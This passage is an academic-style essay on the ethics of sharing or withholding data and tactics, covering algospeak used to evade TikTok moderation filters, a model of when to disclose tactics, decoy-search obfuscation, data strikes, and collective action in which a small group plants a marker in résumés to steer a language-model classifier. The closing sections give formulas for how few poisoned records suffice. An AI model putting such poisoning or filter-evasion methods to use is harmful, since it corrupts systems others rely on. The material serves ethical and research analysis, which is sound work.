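Data can also help people who took no part in collecting them. Most people accept some duty to help others when the need is serious and helping takes little effort or risk. Suppose a hospital's dictation software mishears doctors with Vietnamese accents and puts wrong doses in patients' notes. If 50 Vietnamese speakers could fix this by each reading aloud for an hour, at no risk to themselves, they would have a strong reason to do it.

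Speakers would have less reason to share their recordings if the hospital could easily pay others, or if the developer wouldn't promise to use the recordings only to improve the hospital's software. A duty to rescue patients from bad software is also hard to defend if the next release is likely to bring the errors back.

When a system harms people by finding them, one member's decision to share data can help some people and harm others. In the agency example, sharing would spare 200 people a false flag but expose 40 more to a correct one. A member who isn't among the 100 would be helping most of the group at the expense of those who are. Many philosophers think the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, which would be a reason to withhold the data even if sharing it slightly lowered the total harm. The agency could spare everyone the false flags by not using the software.

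With Medicaid, a parent's duty to a child can be a reason both to share data and to withhold it. Most children of immigrants are US citizens, and 14% of the immigrant parents KFF surveyed said that a child had missed or delayed care because of immigration fears. A parent has a duty to get a sick child to a doctor, but the child also needs the parent to stay in the country. States can't demand the immigration status of relatives who aren't applying for coverage, so a mother can enrol her citizen son without declaring her own status, although their address still goes into the records.

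### Whether silence wrongs the listener

Another argument for sharing is that withholding information wrongs the person who asked for it. In *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson examine epistemic paternalism, which might seem to wrong people in this way. It means interfering with someone's inquiry without consulting them, partly to leave them better informed. Courts do this when they hide a defendant's criminal record from jurors, who might give it too much weight.

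Joly Chock and Matheson argue that the self-silencing Dotson called testimonial smothering is paternalism of this kind. In Dotson's example, a Black woman who keeps quiet about domestic violence protects her listener from a false belief about Black men without asking first. But they argue that she does nothing wrong. All her reasons favor silence, since speaking would mislead the listener and harm other people, and the listener has already given her good evidence of how the conversation would go. They add that a duty to speak would require her to contribute to further injustice against herself.

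"Paternalism" may be the wrong word even here, because the woman is mainly protecting Black men, as Joly Chock and Matheson acknowledge. The word fits many other refusals even less well. An ICE officer who reads an address understands it, and withholding it leaves the officer worse informed. A defence based on the listener's incompetence therefore can't justify withholding the address.

A better defence is that the officer had no claim to the address. People don't generally owe strangers personal information, least of all strangers who plan to use it against them. McWilliams (2024) makes a related point in *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice*. Philosophers have mostly studied audiences that can't or won't hear, understand or believe what marginalised people tell them, but McWilliams argues that a powerful audience's reaction to testimony can also be a source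 of injustice.

Silence can still wrong a listener if it comes from the speaker's prejudice. Carmona (2022), in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, uses the term "testimonial void" for cases where a speaker withholds something, wrongly assuming that the listener couldn't do anything useful with it. Under Franco, for example, Spain gave girls a separate curriculum that prepared them to be wives and mothers. In *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone starts hiding the family business from his wife, Kay, although she had coped well with what he told her earlier. Unlike in smothering, Carmona explains, the speaker expects failure because of their own prejudice rather than anything the listener has done.

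A community could make the same mistake. Suppose its members say nothing to a young engineer about why a chatbot offends them, only because they assume engineers never understand such things. She might have a fair complaint. Carmona's remedy would be to tell her a little, ask some questions and see how she responds.

But Carmona denies that marginalised people are responsible for educating those with more power. Engaging is desirable if they feel safe and the other person is open to correction, and the more powerful party should do more of the work. Since developers usually have more power than the people whose data they want, they are more likely to commit testimonial void in a damaging way. A company that doesn't explain to elderly speakers what a voice model can do, because it assumes they wouldn't understand, withholds information they need to decide whether to share their data.

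### The cost of explaining

Sharing knowledge also takes work. In *Epistemic Exploitation*, Berenstain (2016) uses the title phrase for cases in which privileged people compel marginalised people to teach them about the oppression they face. The work is usually unpaid and often distressing, and it takes time that marginalised people could spend on other things. Berenstain thinks they lose this time even when the lesson succeeds.

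Berenstain imagines a Black woman, Amina, who tells a white stranger not to touch her hair. A white acquaintance then asks Amina why she was so rude. She can give him a tiring explanation of why the stranger's behaviour was racist, or she can decline and risk looking like the stereotype of an angry Black woman. If she explains, he may doubt her, and she will have to explain even more.

The transgender tester who found a chatbot's answers hurtful could face a similar choice. If the staff ask for evidence that other users would mind, she may only get more questions if she writes a page of reasons, but if she doesn't, they may record her complaint as unsupported.

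Berenstain counts even some well-intentioned requests to learn as exploitation, which seems too broad if the person can ignore the request without penalty. In *Epistemic exploitation in education*, Dunne and Kotsonis (2022) also scrutinise some of the wrongs she attributes to the practice. In *Epistemic Entrapment*, Neal (2018) agrees that Berenstain has identified ways of inquiring that people should avoid, but thinks her account creates barriers of its own. Neal thinks the real problem is that marginalised people lose the right to leave the conversation without a penalty. That gives developers a clearer test, which an invitation to paid work passes if people can decline or quit without losing anything. Berenstain agrees that people may freely choose to teach others about their oppression.

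Refusing can also harm a group when nobody has threatened a penalty. Radi (2022), in *Epistemic extortion, between epistemic obligation and political duty*, describes institutions that ask trans activists and scholars to help with a project that will affect trans people and will go ahead with or without them. The project may do more damage if they refuse, but those who help typically work as unpaid outside collaborators while the institution's staff get the salaries and the credit. Radi calls this epistemic extortion and thinks it can happen even when the officials mean well.

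Radi notes that the philosophers Tamara Jugov and Lea Ypi argue that members of oppressed groups have a responsibility to intervene. If that is right, the responsibility has to be limited, or any institution could create a duty to work for it by starting a bad project. The responsibility is most plausible where a little advice would prevent serious harm and the institution is likely to follow it.

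Radi's example of a badly designed project is Argentina's 2022 census. It was the country's first census that could identify trans people, because it asked about both the sex recorded at birth and gender identity. But the section on live births was only for "women", so it was not designed to count children born to trans men. Someone who understood the problem could have explained it in a few minutes. Advising on whether the census could keep trans people's answers confidential would have taken much longer, and a mistake there could have put them in danger.

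## Keeping tactics secret

A tactic loses its value once the operator of the system it targets learns about it. If a group finds a spelling that a platform's moderation filter misses, the spelling works only until the platform adds it to the filter. Some other knowledge can be shared without this loss, such as advice to a statistics office on how a census should count trans people. A group that would gladly share its recordings may therefore have good reason to keep its tactics secret.

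### Resistance meant to go unnoticed

From 1978 to 1980, the political scientist James C. Scott studied a Malaysian village of about seventy rice-farming households. Combine-harvesters had recently eliminated two-thirds of the wage work open to small farmers and landless labourers. The villagers mostly conformed in public and kept their gossip, rude nicknames and contempt private. In *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott calls tactics such as foot-dragging, feigned ignorance, pilfering and false compliance "everyday forms of resistance". These tactics need little planning and avoid open confrontation, which has been dangerous for most poor people throughout history. Enough small evasions can leave an army short of conscripts or make a tax impossible to collect.

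In a later book, *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, Scott contrasted the "public transcript" with the "hidden transcript". The public transcript is how subordinate people talk and act in front of those with power over them, and the hidden transcript is what they say where those people can't observe them. Understanding Society's *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) quotes his example of slaves who choked back their anger in front of their masters but could voice it in their quarters. Anyone who saw only the public performance might conclude that the slaves accepted their position. In a chapter that Claustrophobia Collective (2009) reposted, Scott compares such struggles to infrared light and says they are invisible largely by design.

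A platform can misread its users in the same way. If people disguise every mention of a subject, the platform will count fewer violations, and its staff may believe the rule is working.

Unlike the slaves, who had somewhere to talk unobserved, people who post in public have to use their disguised words in front of the platform. Disguised words are also not always acts of resistance. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell objected in 1990 that Scott read too much resistance into peasants' small acts, and a student columnist admits in The DePaulia's *Dodging the algorithm* to using TikTok's euphemisms without noticing.

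### When telling a developer pays

Suppose a group tells a developer about a tactic, and the developer either fixes the unjust rule that made the tactic necessary or blocks the tactic. A fix brings the group a gain of G, a block costs it L, and p is the chance of a fix. On average, telling changes the group's position by

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if

p > L / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 5, telling the developer about a tactic is worthwhile only if the chance of a fix is above one third. If the tactic protects someone from deportation, L might be 190, and the chance would have to be above 95%. If the developer is about to discover the tactic anyway, L might be 1, and a 10% chance would be enough.

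The developer might also do nothing, which leaves the group no better or worse off. Telling the developer is then worthwhile if a fix is more than L/G times as likely as a block. In the first example, this means a fix must be more than half as likely as a block.

G includes only what revealing the tactic adds. A group can often report the posts a filter wrongly removed without explaining how it now gets around the filter. If an ordinary complaint would work just as well, G is zero and the group shouldn't reveal the tactic, whatever the odds. The tactic is worth revealing mainly when it supplies evidence the complaint lacks. For example, if changing the spelling of one word is enough to save a post, the filter is probably reacting to the word rather than to what the post says.

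A well-meaning developer can't bind its successors or the clients who buy its software. Suppose the chance of a fix is 60%, but there is a 50% chance that a new owner will soon reverse the fix and block the tactic. The chance of a lasting fix is then 30%, below the one-third threshold. Control of TikTok passed to US investors on 22 January 2026, and The DePaulia reports that many users felt pushed to censor themselves even more carefully. The new owners presumably had access to anything creators had explained to the company under the old ones.

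In some places the developer may not be free to fix the rule. In interviews with 21 queer users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, participants said moderators sometimes gave them direct explanations, which is rare on Western platforms. But they thought the moderation also reflected the state's homophobia, which no moderator could change.

A group can't undo a disclosure, so it has reason to wait when p is uncertain, although the filter keeps removing posts in the meantime. The group can also test the developer at little risk by reporting a wrongful removal or a tactic that no longer works and seeing how the developer responds. However, secrecy may fail because any member can reveal a shared tactic, and everyone who relies on it bears the loss.

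### Disguised words on TikTok

"Algospeak" is the popular name for the respellings, substitute words and emoji that people use to stop automated moderation from recognising a subject. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used it, most of them in the United States. The creators' videos covered subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books and comedy.

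The creators said they were mostly protecting videos that broke no rules. One had written the word "harassment" on an educational video about sexual assault, and TikTok removed the video for harassment or bullying. Such videos stayed up when the word was partly censored. TikTok also removed a sex educator's anatomical diagram while leaving explicit videos up. The creators said the moderation system ignored context, removed videos at random, missed real violations and was biased against marginalised people.

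They also expected their codes to stop working eventually. One estimated that the codes worked 90% of the time and that TikTok detected them otherwise. Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon detects a respelling, and people then move to new codes, images or gestures. When the researchers searched TikTok for 70 known terms, three terms, two of which referred to suicide, brought up no videos, only reminders of the rules or crisis line numbers. A crisis line may help someone in danger more than a video would, so blocking a code can help some of the people who search for it.

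Creators had to guess what the filter restricted. One who talked openly about abortion rights was surprised that others disguised the word "abortion", and doubted that TikTok was checking for it. The Star's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that when a post fails, its creator can't tell whether the algorithm suppressed it or the video was bad. People may therefore keep a useless tactic secret, or avoid a subject that was never restricted.

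The interviews can't show how much algospeak is harmless, because the researchers left out videos with graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, and only 19 of the 198 creators they contacted took part. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024), a survey of 627 British users, found that marginalised users often felt censored for posts within the rules. Feeling censored doesn't prove that they were, but the paper also cites stronger evidence from leaked documents, published by the German news site Netzpolitik, which revealed that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed posts featuring marginalised people, including disabled people.

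### Users' theories about moderation

A folk theory is an ordinary person's causal explanation of how a system works. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from racial, gender or sexual minorities who had lost a post or an account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. All of them had folk theories about why. The most common response was to use coded language, and others posted less or left. Coded language could have a drawback even when it worked, since one participant worried that some readers wouldn't understand the euphemisms.

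Mayworm and colleagues propose that platforms collect these theories while testing new features and use them to find faults in their moderation. For instance, Facebook removed a transgender man's photographs of his surgery for "nudity", although its rules made an exception for such pictures. He concluded that the software couldn't tell them from other topless photographs. Engineers could test his theory in an afternoon by running permitted pictures through the filter.

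One nonbinary participant believed that Instagram's nudity policy discriminated against people who weren't cisgender men. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, later supported this theory. It overturned the removal of two posts by trans and nonbinary users raising money for surgery, and recommended that Meta clarify the policy. The case challenged the policy without requiring anyone to reveal how to get around it.

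The proposal is for platforms that want to treat marginalised users better. For any other platform, the same theories could be a list of loopholes to close. But some theories reveal more than others. "The filter can't recognise surgery photographs" describes a fault without revealing a tactic. One participant's advice on which comments help a Facebook post to spread, and which make Facebook suppress it, would show the company exactly what people were doing. Another participant thought that Twitter missed transphobic slurs in languages other than English. This also describes a tactic, but it is the abusers who use it, so their targets would lose nothing by reporting it.

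Mayworm and colleagues go too far when they say that the theories' accuracy matters less than their existence, which they treat as proof that platforms fail marginalised users. They recruited people who already objected to a removal, so it isn't surprising that everyone had a theory critical of the platform. Accuracy also matters a great deal to an engineer deciding what to repair and to a group deciding whether a tactic is worth protecting.

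### How much disguise readers can follow

A disguise that nobody can read is useless, however well it fools the filter. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, model this trade-off. Let U be the share of readers who understand a message and D the chance that the filter catches it. The best amount of disguise for the writer is the one that maximises

U × (1 − D)

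Both U and D fall as the disguise gets heavier. Suppose a sex educator has three options:

| Wording | Readers who understand (U) | Chance the filter catches it (D) | Expected share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Moderate disguise | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Heavy disguise | 20% | 5% | 19% |

She should choose the moderate disguise, which reaches 56%. If she explains it to the platform and the platform blocks it, her best remaining option reaches 19%, a loss of 37 points. If the platform fixes the rule, she can write plainly and reach everyone, a gain of 44 points. Telling the platform raises her expected reach only if the chance of a fix is above 37/(44 + 37), or about 46%.

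To test the model, Fillies and colleagues took 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised each in seven ways at five strengths, which gave 700 messages. They asked seven language models to judge whether each message was misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the original words. As the disguise got heavier, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of language model and disguise type, and reconstruction got significantly worse in 33.

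No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much disguise human readers can follow. According to the paper's theory, readers who share a culture and a history of conversation can follow more of it. The educator's regular viewers might understand a code that gets past a filter but confuses strangers, though she may want strangers to learn something too. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are older, and newer ones may recognise more disguises.

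Fillies and colleagues want to strengthen moderation, and they model the writer as a "malicious actor" spreading misinformation or abuse, but the same mathematics applies to the sex educator. A filter that gets better at recognising disguised words, but not at judging what people mean by them, will block more sex education along with more misinformation.

### What researchers should publish

Research on behalf of a group can end up helping the people the group is hiding from. Steen and colleagues, who wanted moderation to take context into account, published their list of 70 terms. *Simple LLM based approach to counter algospeak*, a 2024 paper by two other researchers, used those examples to classify types of algospeak. The 2026 experiment took its seven types of disguise from that classification.

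The list probably did little damage, since Steen and colleagues compiled it from news articles and public posts, and TikTok could have done the same. The table describing their participants may be a bigger problem. It gives each one's follower count, total likes, number of videos and subject as of July 2022. Readers can't easily identify the participants from this, but TikTok probably could by checking its own records.

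Scott faced a similar difficulty. He disguised the names of the village and its families, but admitted that more than one villager would feel he had abused their hospitality by writing the book. False names can protect a man who pilfers rice from his landlord, but landlords who read the book can still learn about the practice.

The usual disclosure rule in computer security is little help when users rely on a flaw for protection. Researchers who find a flaw typically tell the product's maker privately and give it time to repair the flaw before they publish, because the flaw endangers users. Here, telling the maker first would alert the party the users are hiding from. Researchers should instead consult the people who use the tactic. One interviewee's consent isn't enough, because she can't consent for the others who use it, just as a DNA donor can't consent for her relatives.

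Fillies and colleagues recognise that their work could help abusers, so they share the full dataset, prompts and code only with researchers who have a documented agenda in safety, governance or reducing harm. But they don't consider people who disguise lawful posts in their ethics statement, and the researchers who qualify for access are those most likely to build better filters.

A reasonable default is to publish wrongful removals in detail and working tactics sparingly, much as Simpson left out what would not serve her community. Reformers usually need evidence of the removals. If the tactics are withheld, though, other researchers can't check the findings, and people who need a tactic can't learn it from the paper. This matters little for a code like "unalive", which people now use in ordinary conversation and researchers can safely print. It matters more when a tactic works but few of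 the people it would protect have heard of it. In that case, the researcher may do better to pass it on through trusted organisations.

### Abusers have secrets too

Harassers and racists also disguise their words. Pluralistic's *Content moderation is a security problem* lists altered spellings that get slurs past a filter, and the multiple parentheses that antisemites put around names. A critic could ask why secrecy would be acceptable for sex educators but not for harassers and racists.

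Anyone who defends a secret tactic has to show that the rule it evades is unjust, or that the operator applies it unjustly. Neither secrecy nor a sense of persecution is evidence of that. Ungless and colleagues describe a 2021 survey in which Black, trans and conservative users all reported high rates of post removal. Black and trans users often lost posts that followed the rules, while conservatives typically lost posts that broke rules on hate speech or misinformation.

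The decision is harder when educators and abusers use the same code. Suppose that blocking it would do 5 units of harm to the educators but spare the group 3 units of harm from abuse. The net loss is then 2, and with G = 10, the chance of a fix needed to justify telling the developer falls from one third to one sixth. If the code does more harm than good, the group has reason to report it even if no fix follows.

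### Secrecy as weak security

Security engineers distrust any protection that fails once an opponent learns how it works. Pluralistic applies this principle to platforms, which keep their moderation rules secret so that abusers can't exploit them. Committed trolls have time to discover the rules by trial and error, while their victims remain unaware of them. The trolls can then stay just inside the rules, goad a victim into breaking one, and report the victim.

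The same criticism applies to secret tactics. A platform can find a respelling without anyone's help, so a group that relies on one should expect it to stop working, and would be safer with a better rule or a right to appeal.

But weak protection can be worth keeping when nothing stronger is available. A good encryption system stays secure even when everyone knows its design, because its users share a secret key. Encryption can't replace a disguised word in a public post, which has to make sense to strangers who have no key. Even according to Pluralistic, secrecy stops some attackers. Delay is also useful, since a disguised spelling that works for three months protects the posts made in that time.

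Platforms could defend their own secrecy in the same way, but they have less excuse because they have power over users that a person who respells a word doesn't have over them. A platform that removes someone's post owes that person an explanation. Publishing clear rules would also make many tactics unnecessary, because creators could stop disguising words that the platform permits.

### Kant's publicity test

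Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it couldn't make the principle behind it public. He judged rebellion wrong by this test, even against a tyrant, because rebels would defeat their own plan by announcing it. A secret tactic seems to fail the test for the same reason.

A community can sometimes keep the details of a tactic secret while being open about its existence and purpose. A refuge for women escaping violence keeps its address secret, but the practice and the reasons for it are widely known. Creators have told researchers and reporters that they disguise words to keep lawful posts from being removed. The practice has continued despite the publicity, and only the current codes need to stay secret.

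Some justified practices would fail if people even admitted to them. People who hid Jewish families from the Nazis could not announce that they were hiding anyone, because the police would have searched their homes. If Kant's publicity test condemns them, the test is wrong, at least when the audience includes the persecutor. A better test is whether people could defend their principle to someone fair-minded who had no power to punish them for it. The families' protectors could easily have done so, but a harasser who disguises threats would struggle to, because a fair-minded listener would take the victim's interests as seriously as the harasser's.

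Kant acknowledged that his test can identify unjust principles but can't confirm that a principle is just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide an unjust one. An immigration agency, for example, can publish its plan to find people through their medical records, while the people it is looking for have to keep their ways of avoiding it secret.

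## False data and data strikes

People who can't avoid a surveillance system can sometimes confuse it. During the Second World War, Allied bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil-backed paper cut to half the wavelength of the German radar. Each strip showed up as a dot, so the radar operator knew a plane was there but couldn't tell which dot it was. Brunton and Nissenbaum (2015), in *A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest*, treat this as perhaps the simplest case of obfuscation. Obfuscation means adding false, ambiguous or misleading data to make collection or analysis less useful.

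Abstaining leaves a gap in the data, whereas obfuscation adds noise. A woman who doesn't want a search engine to know about her illness can stop searching for it, or she can hide her searches among decoys. *Trackmenot* (Howe and Nissenbaum, 2009) describes a browser extension that sends decoy searches made from phrases it finds on the web. If it sends nine decoys for every real search, and the company can't tell them apart, any one search has a 10% chance of being real. She still gets her information, which she wouldn't if she abstained. But an analyst, who can usually see that a record is missing, can't easily spot a false one because it looks like any other.

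Brunton and Nissenbaum wrote for people who can't reasonably abstain from data collection. Their earlier paper, *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, says that refusal isn't practical because so many essential transactions involve it. *The Fantasy of Opting Out* lists some of the consequences of refusing, such as losing access to many forms of credit and insurance and paying more for groceries.

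### Four objections to obfuscation

After a lecture on TrackMeNot, a woman in the audience said she was deeply troubled by praise for deceit. Brunton and Nissenbaum answer her objection about dishonesty, as well as objections about waste, free riding and data pollution.

In *Obfuscation*, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum accept that obfuscation usually misleads somebody. They think most people would excuse a lie that prevents serious harm or resists coercion, so obfuscation needs a legitimate purpose, though that alone doesn't justify every method. Neil Chilson's review of the book, *Hiding in Plain Sight* in Issues in Science and Technology, wishes they had asked whether all obfuscation is lying. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight* mentions shoppers who pool their purchases on shared discount cards. Those purchases are real, whereas TrackMeNot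 generates searches whose results nobody wants.

It probably matters more whether the user has made a statement to someone, as they do when they fill in a medical form that a doctor may act on. Typing a search isn't a statement, and users don't promise to search only for things they're curious about.

Critics call decoy searches wasteful because they use bandwidth and the search company's servers. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that people can't call a use wasteful until they agree on which uses are worthwhile. Nobody complains when someone searches for "ninja turtle", and the decoys use little bandwidth compared with video. But they would rarely excuse flooding a system until it stops working, unless its operator were doing something oppressive or clearly unfair.

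Chilson answers that, by long-standing law and custom, the owner of a resource is the main judge of whether someone is wasting it. That is fair for servers that Google pays for, but a company's right to ban decoy searches doesn't show that the searches do much harm. Decoy questions to a chatbot would be harder to defend, since writing an answer takes more computing than looking up a list of web pages.

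Obfuscators could be free riding on other users, because a company may concentrate on everyone else if obfuscators become harder to profile. They could also be free riding on the company, because they use a free service while withholding the data that fund it. Brunton and Nissenbaum see no wrong in this if the tool is freely available and people who don't use it are no worse off. They add that companies take personal data on terms that users had little part in setting, so the company may be the one taking advantage.

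Chilson thinks they overlook the usual economic worry that a service may disappear if everyone uses it without paying. Whether this would happen depends on the tool. If everyone used TrackMeNot, a search company could still show an advertisement for shoes to someone searching for shoes, because that doesn't require a profile of the person. AdNauseam, another browser extension, clicks on every advertisement it loads. If everyone used it, and companies couldn't filter out the clicks, advertisers would stop paying by the click, and some free websites would probably close.

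The last objection is that false data pollute a dataset. Brunton and Nissenbaum point out that people protect rivers from pollution because rivers are valuable, and that a company has to show its database is valuable too. A database that predicts who will click on an advertisement may not be valuable. For a public health database, they argue that the person supplying false data must justify doing so, though they also ask how much risk the database imposes on the people in it.

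Some noise does little harm to statistics if researchers know how much there is. Suppose they ask 1,000 people whether they have skipped medical care. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. About 250 people will say "yes" by chance. If 450 say "yes" in total, then about 200 of the 500 truthful answers were "yes", so the true rate is about 40%. No single "yes" shows for certain that the person skipped care. The researchers couldn't make the same correction if people lied whenever they felt like it, because they wouldn't know how many answers were false.

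Uncoordinated lies can also hurt a small community more than anyone else. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 people in a health database belong to one community, and 40 of the 200 hide their diabetes. The overall recorded diabetes rate falls by only 0.04 percentage points, but the community's recorded rate falls by 20 points, and a health service might then send the community less help. Chilson gives a similar example, in which an ethnic group falsifies its census forms, and calls the result a self-imposed "data desert".

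Richards and Hartzog (2017), in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, object that obfuscation spreads distrust. They call it second-best privacy that people have to grab for themselves, and would prefer laws that make companies honest, discreet, protective and loyal towards the people whose data they hold. Brunton and Nissenbaum had already argued that legal reform is slow, and that advertisers had by most accounts sabotaged an attempt to let people switch off tracking in their browsers. A community can campaign for a better law and use decoys until it passes. The objection is more persuasive when the false data go to someone who has earned trust, such as a clinic that keeps its patients' records confidential.

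### Whether the user has to be the weaker party

Brunton and Nissenbaum call obfuscation a weapon of the weak, Scott's phrase for the small evasions of people who can't risk open defiance. Both of their political arguments for it concern people with little power.

One argument for obfuscation applies the maximin rule from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* to disputes in which neither side has a clearly better ethical claim. The rule favours the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. By this reasoning, people who don't know what companies hold about them, and can't negotiate, are among the worst off in an economy that runs on data, so a just policy should let them obfuscate even if this does the companies some harm.

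The other argument comes from Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as security against arbitrary interference. On this view, a person is unfree if somebody could interfere with her at will, even if nobody ever does. A company that can use a secret profile to deny her a loan has that power. A review of the book, *Remain in light*, finds this argument perhaps more insightful than Rawls's.

Chilson doubts that obfuscation favours the weak. He says ordinary people are already obscure, while a celebrity on an elevator camera has much more to hide. In their book, Brunton and Nissenbaum acknowledge that the powerful also use obfuscation, citing allies of the Russian government who used automated Twitter accounts to drown out protesters in 2011. But they argue that the powerful seldom need it because they have lawyers, secrecy laws and secure phones.

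Chilson is right that obfuscation doesn't benefit only the weak, but that doesn't defeat the moral argument, which is about who may use it rather than who gains the most from it. A rich man who hides searches about his cancer has a legitimate purpose and harms hardly anyone, so he doesn't need to be weak to justify it. Weakness matters most in disputes over waste and free riding, where the user's interests conflict with the company's and Brunton and Nissenbaum use Rawls's rule to decide between them. The rich man would need a different justification in those disputes.

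Being weak doesn't by itself justify submitting false data, because the data may harm someone even weaker. Brunton and Nissenbaum mention fake ride requests that wasted drivers' time. Similarly, even a poor person who uploads nonsense recordings to a volunteer project for a minority language is working against the volunteers rather than a powerful company.

Chilson also distinguishes between those who watch, since "targeted advertising is not targeted killing". Pettit's argument allows for this distinction. Netflix can do very little to a customer it thinks likes romantic comedies, so it has little arbitrary power over her. It would have more if it sold her viewing history to an insurer.

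### Tests of TrackMeNot

TrackMeNot's developers were responding to two events in 2006, according to Nautilus' *How to Obfuscate*. The US Department of Justice had asked Google for its search logs, and a New York Times reporter had shown that people could be identified from supposedly anonymous logs published by AOL.

The TrackMeNot extension, which hides a user's real searches among decoys, has done badly in tests. In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (2010), Peddinti and Saxena assumed that a search company had a short record of a user's earlier searches. They trained off-the-shelf classifiers on that record and picked out many of the user's real searches from the decoys. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan, 2012) instead grouped searches by meaning. This separated many real searches from the decoys because real searches tend to be related.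 Someone who looks up a symptom, for example, often looks up a treatment next.

Both tests are old. A language model could now write a much more convincing series of decoys, although a search company could use a similar model to look for them. Researchers have also defeated protections that artists add to their work to stop AI models from learning from the images.

A tool that fails to hide a profile may still serve other goals. Brunton and Nissenbaum's list includes buying time, expressing protest and being able to deny having made a particular search. The foil that British bombers dropped over Hamburg in 1943 to confuse German radar only had to work until it reached the ground. But a company can store a search history for years and analyse it again with better software, so decoys aren't a reliable way to hide a search permanently.

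### Data strikes

A data strike, or coordinated withdrawal of data, is meant to lower a system's performance or win a concession. In *"Data Strikes"* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They removed the strikers' data, trained the recommender on the rest, and measured how much worse its suggestions became. They concluded that strikes could be effective, and that users have more power over technology companies than over other companies. Unlike a boycott of a bakery, which leaves the bread as good as before, a data strike can make a recommender worse for the people who keep using it.

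Vincent and other colleagues later described a wider set of options as "data leverage". Besides striking, people can supply data that damage a model, or give their data to a competitor. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) quotes Vincent and colleagues' summary of the options as "reducing, stopping, redirecting, or otherwise manipulating data contributions".

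A data strike usually needs a great many people because extra data bring diminishing returns. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, and that it is now 10 percentage points. If a random 1% of users withdraw all their data, it rises to 10.05 points. If 30% withdraw, it rises to about 12. It would double only if 75% withdrew.

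Recommenders were also an unusually good target because they need a steady supply of new ratings as people's tastes change and new films come out. A developer training a language model, by contrast, can keep using text it copied years ago.

Some campaigns withhold labor as well as data. In the #DeclineNow campaign, couriers for the delivery company DoorDash urged one another to turn down low-paying orders. Each refusal gave the company's software evidence that the offer was too low, but it also delayed a customer's delivery, so any effect on pay can't be attributed to the data alone.

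### How a few people can steer a model

Changing data can be much more powerful than withdrawing them. Hardt and colleagues studied what a group can achieve if its members agree to alter their data in the same way. In their main example, freelancers add an unusual mark to their résumés so that a platform's software learns to associate the mark with a skill. A freelancer who later adds the mark would get credit for the skill.

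Suppose the members can also change the label attached to their résumé, so that every marked résumé in the training data says "Python". Hardt and colleagues prove that the group's success is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

The terms are:

- S(α) is the chance that the software gives the chosen label to a random person's résumé once it carries the mark.
- α is the group's share of the people in the training data.
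- ξ (xi) is an upper limit on how common the mark is in unaltered data.
- Δ (delta) measures how strongly the unaltered data favour a different label for marked résumés. It is the largest gap, over all marked résumés, between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the chosen one. It can't exceed 1.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the software is from the best possible classifier for the data it was trained on, with 0 meaning that it is perfect.

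The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of outsiders per group member, which is 99 if the group is 1% of users. Multiplying it by ξ gives the number of outsiders per member who already have the mark, and Δ measures how strongly their data can pull the other way. The group loses only where the outsiders' pull is at least as strong as its own.

In the worst case for Δ, which is 1, a group with α = 1% and a perfect classifier is guaranteed at least 90% success if one unaltered résumé in 1,000 has the mark, because the outsiders' pull is 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1. With an imperfect classifier (ε = 5%), the guarantee falls to about 85%. If the classifier is perfect but one unaltered résumé in 100 has the mark, the pull is 0.99 and the guarantee is only 1%. The group might do better, since the formula gives only a minimum. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the result with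 a different term for ε, but the two versions agree when the classifier is perfect.

Rearranging the formula gives a size that is large enough for a target success rate S*:

α = Δξ / (1 − S* − ε/(1 − ε) + Δξ)

For 90% success with a mark found on one résumé in 1,000, and the other values unchanged, this comes to 0.001/0.101, or just under 1% of users. With a mark ten times rarer, 0.1% would be enough.

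Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with ten computing skills. When members could change both the résumé and the label, fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. The mark's position in the résumé hardly mattered, as long as no other résumé contained it. Better-trained models were easier to steer because they learned the false association more thoroughly.

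In another version, members give only true labels. Those who are Python developers add the mark, and the rest leave their résumés alone. This took a few hundred résumés, compared with fewer than 100 when members gave false labels. It avoids much of the objection about dishonesty, since every résumé remains true, though the group still hopes the software will give the label to people who merely copy the mark.

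A group may instead want a model to ignore something, such as a gap in someone's employment. This is harder if the gap really does help to predict the label. The guarantee is then

S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α) / α) × τ − ε / (1 − ε)

where τ (tau) measures how much, on average, knowing about the gap changes the probabilities of the labels. If τ is only 1%, a group needs about 17% of users to be guaranteed 90% success against a perfect classifier. Members also need to know what the platform would predict without the gap, which they can estimate only by pooling their data.

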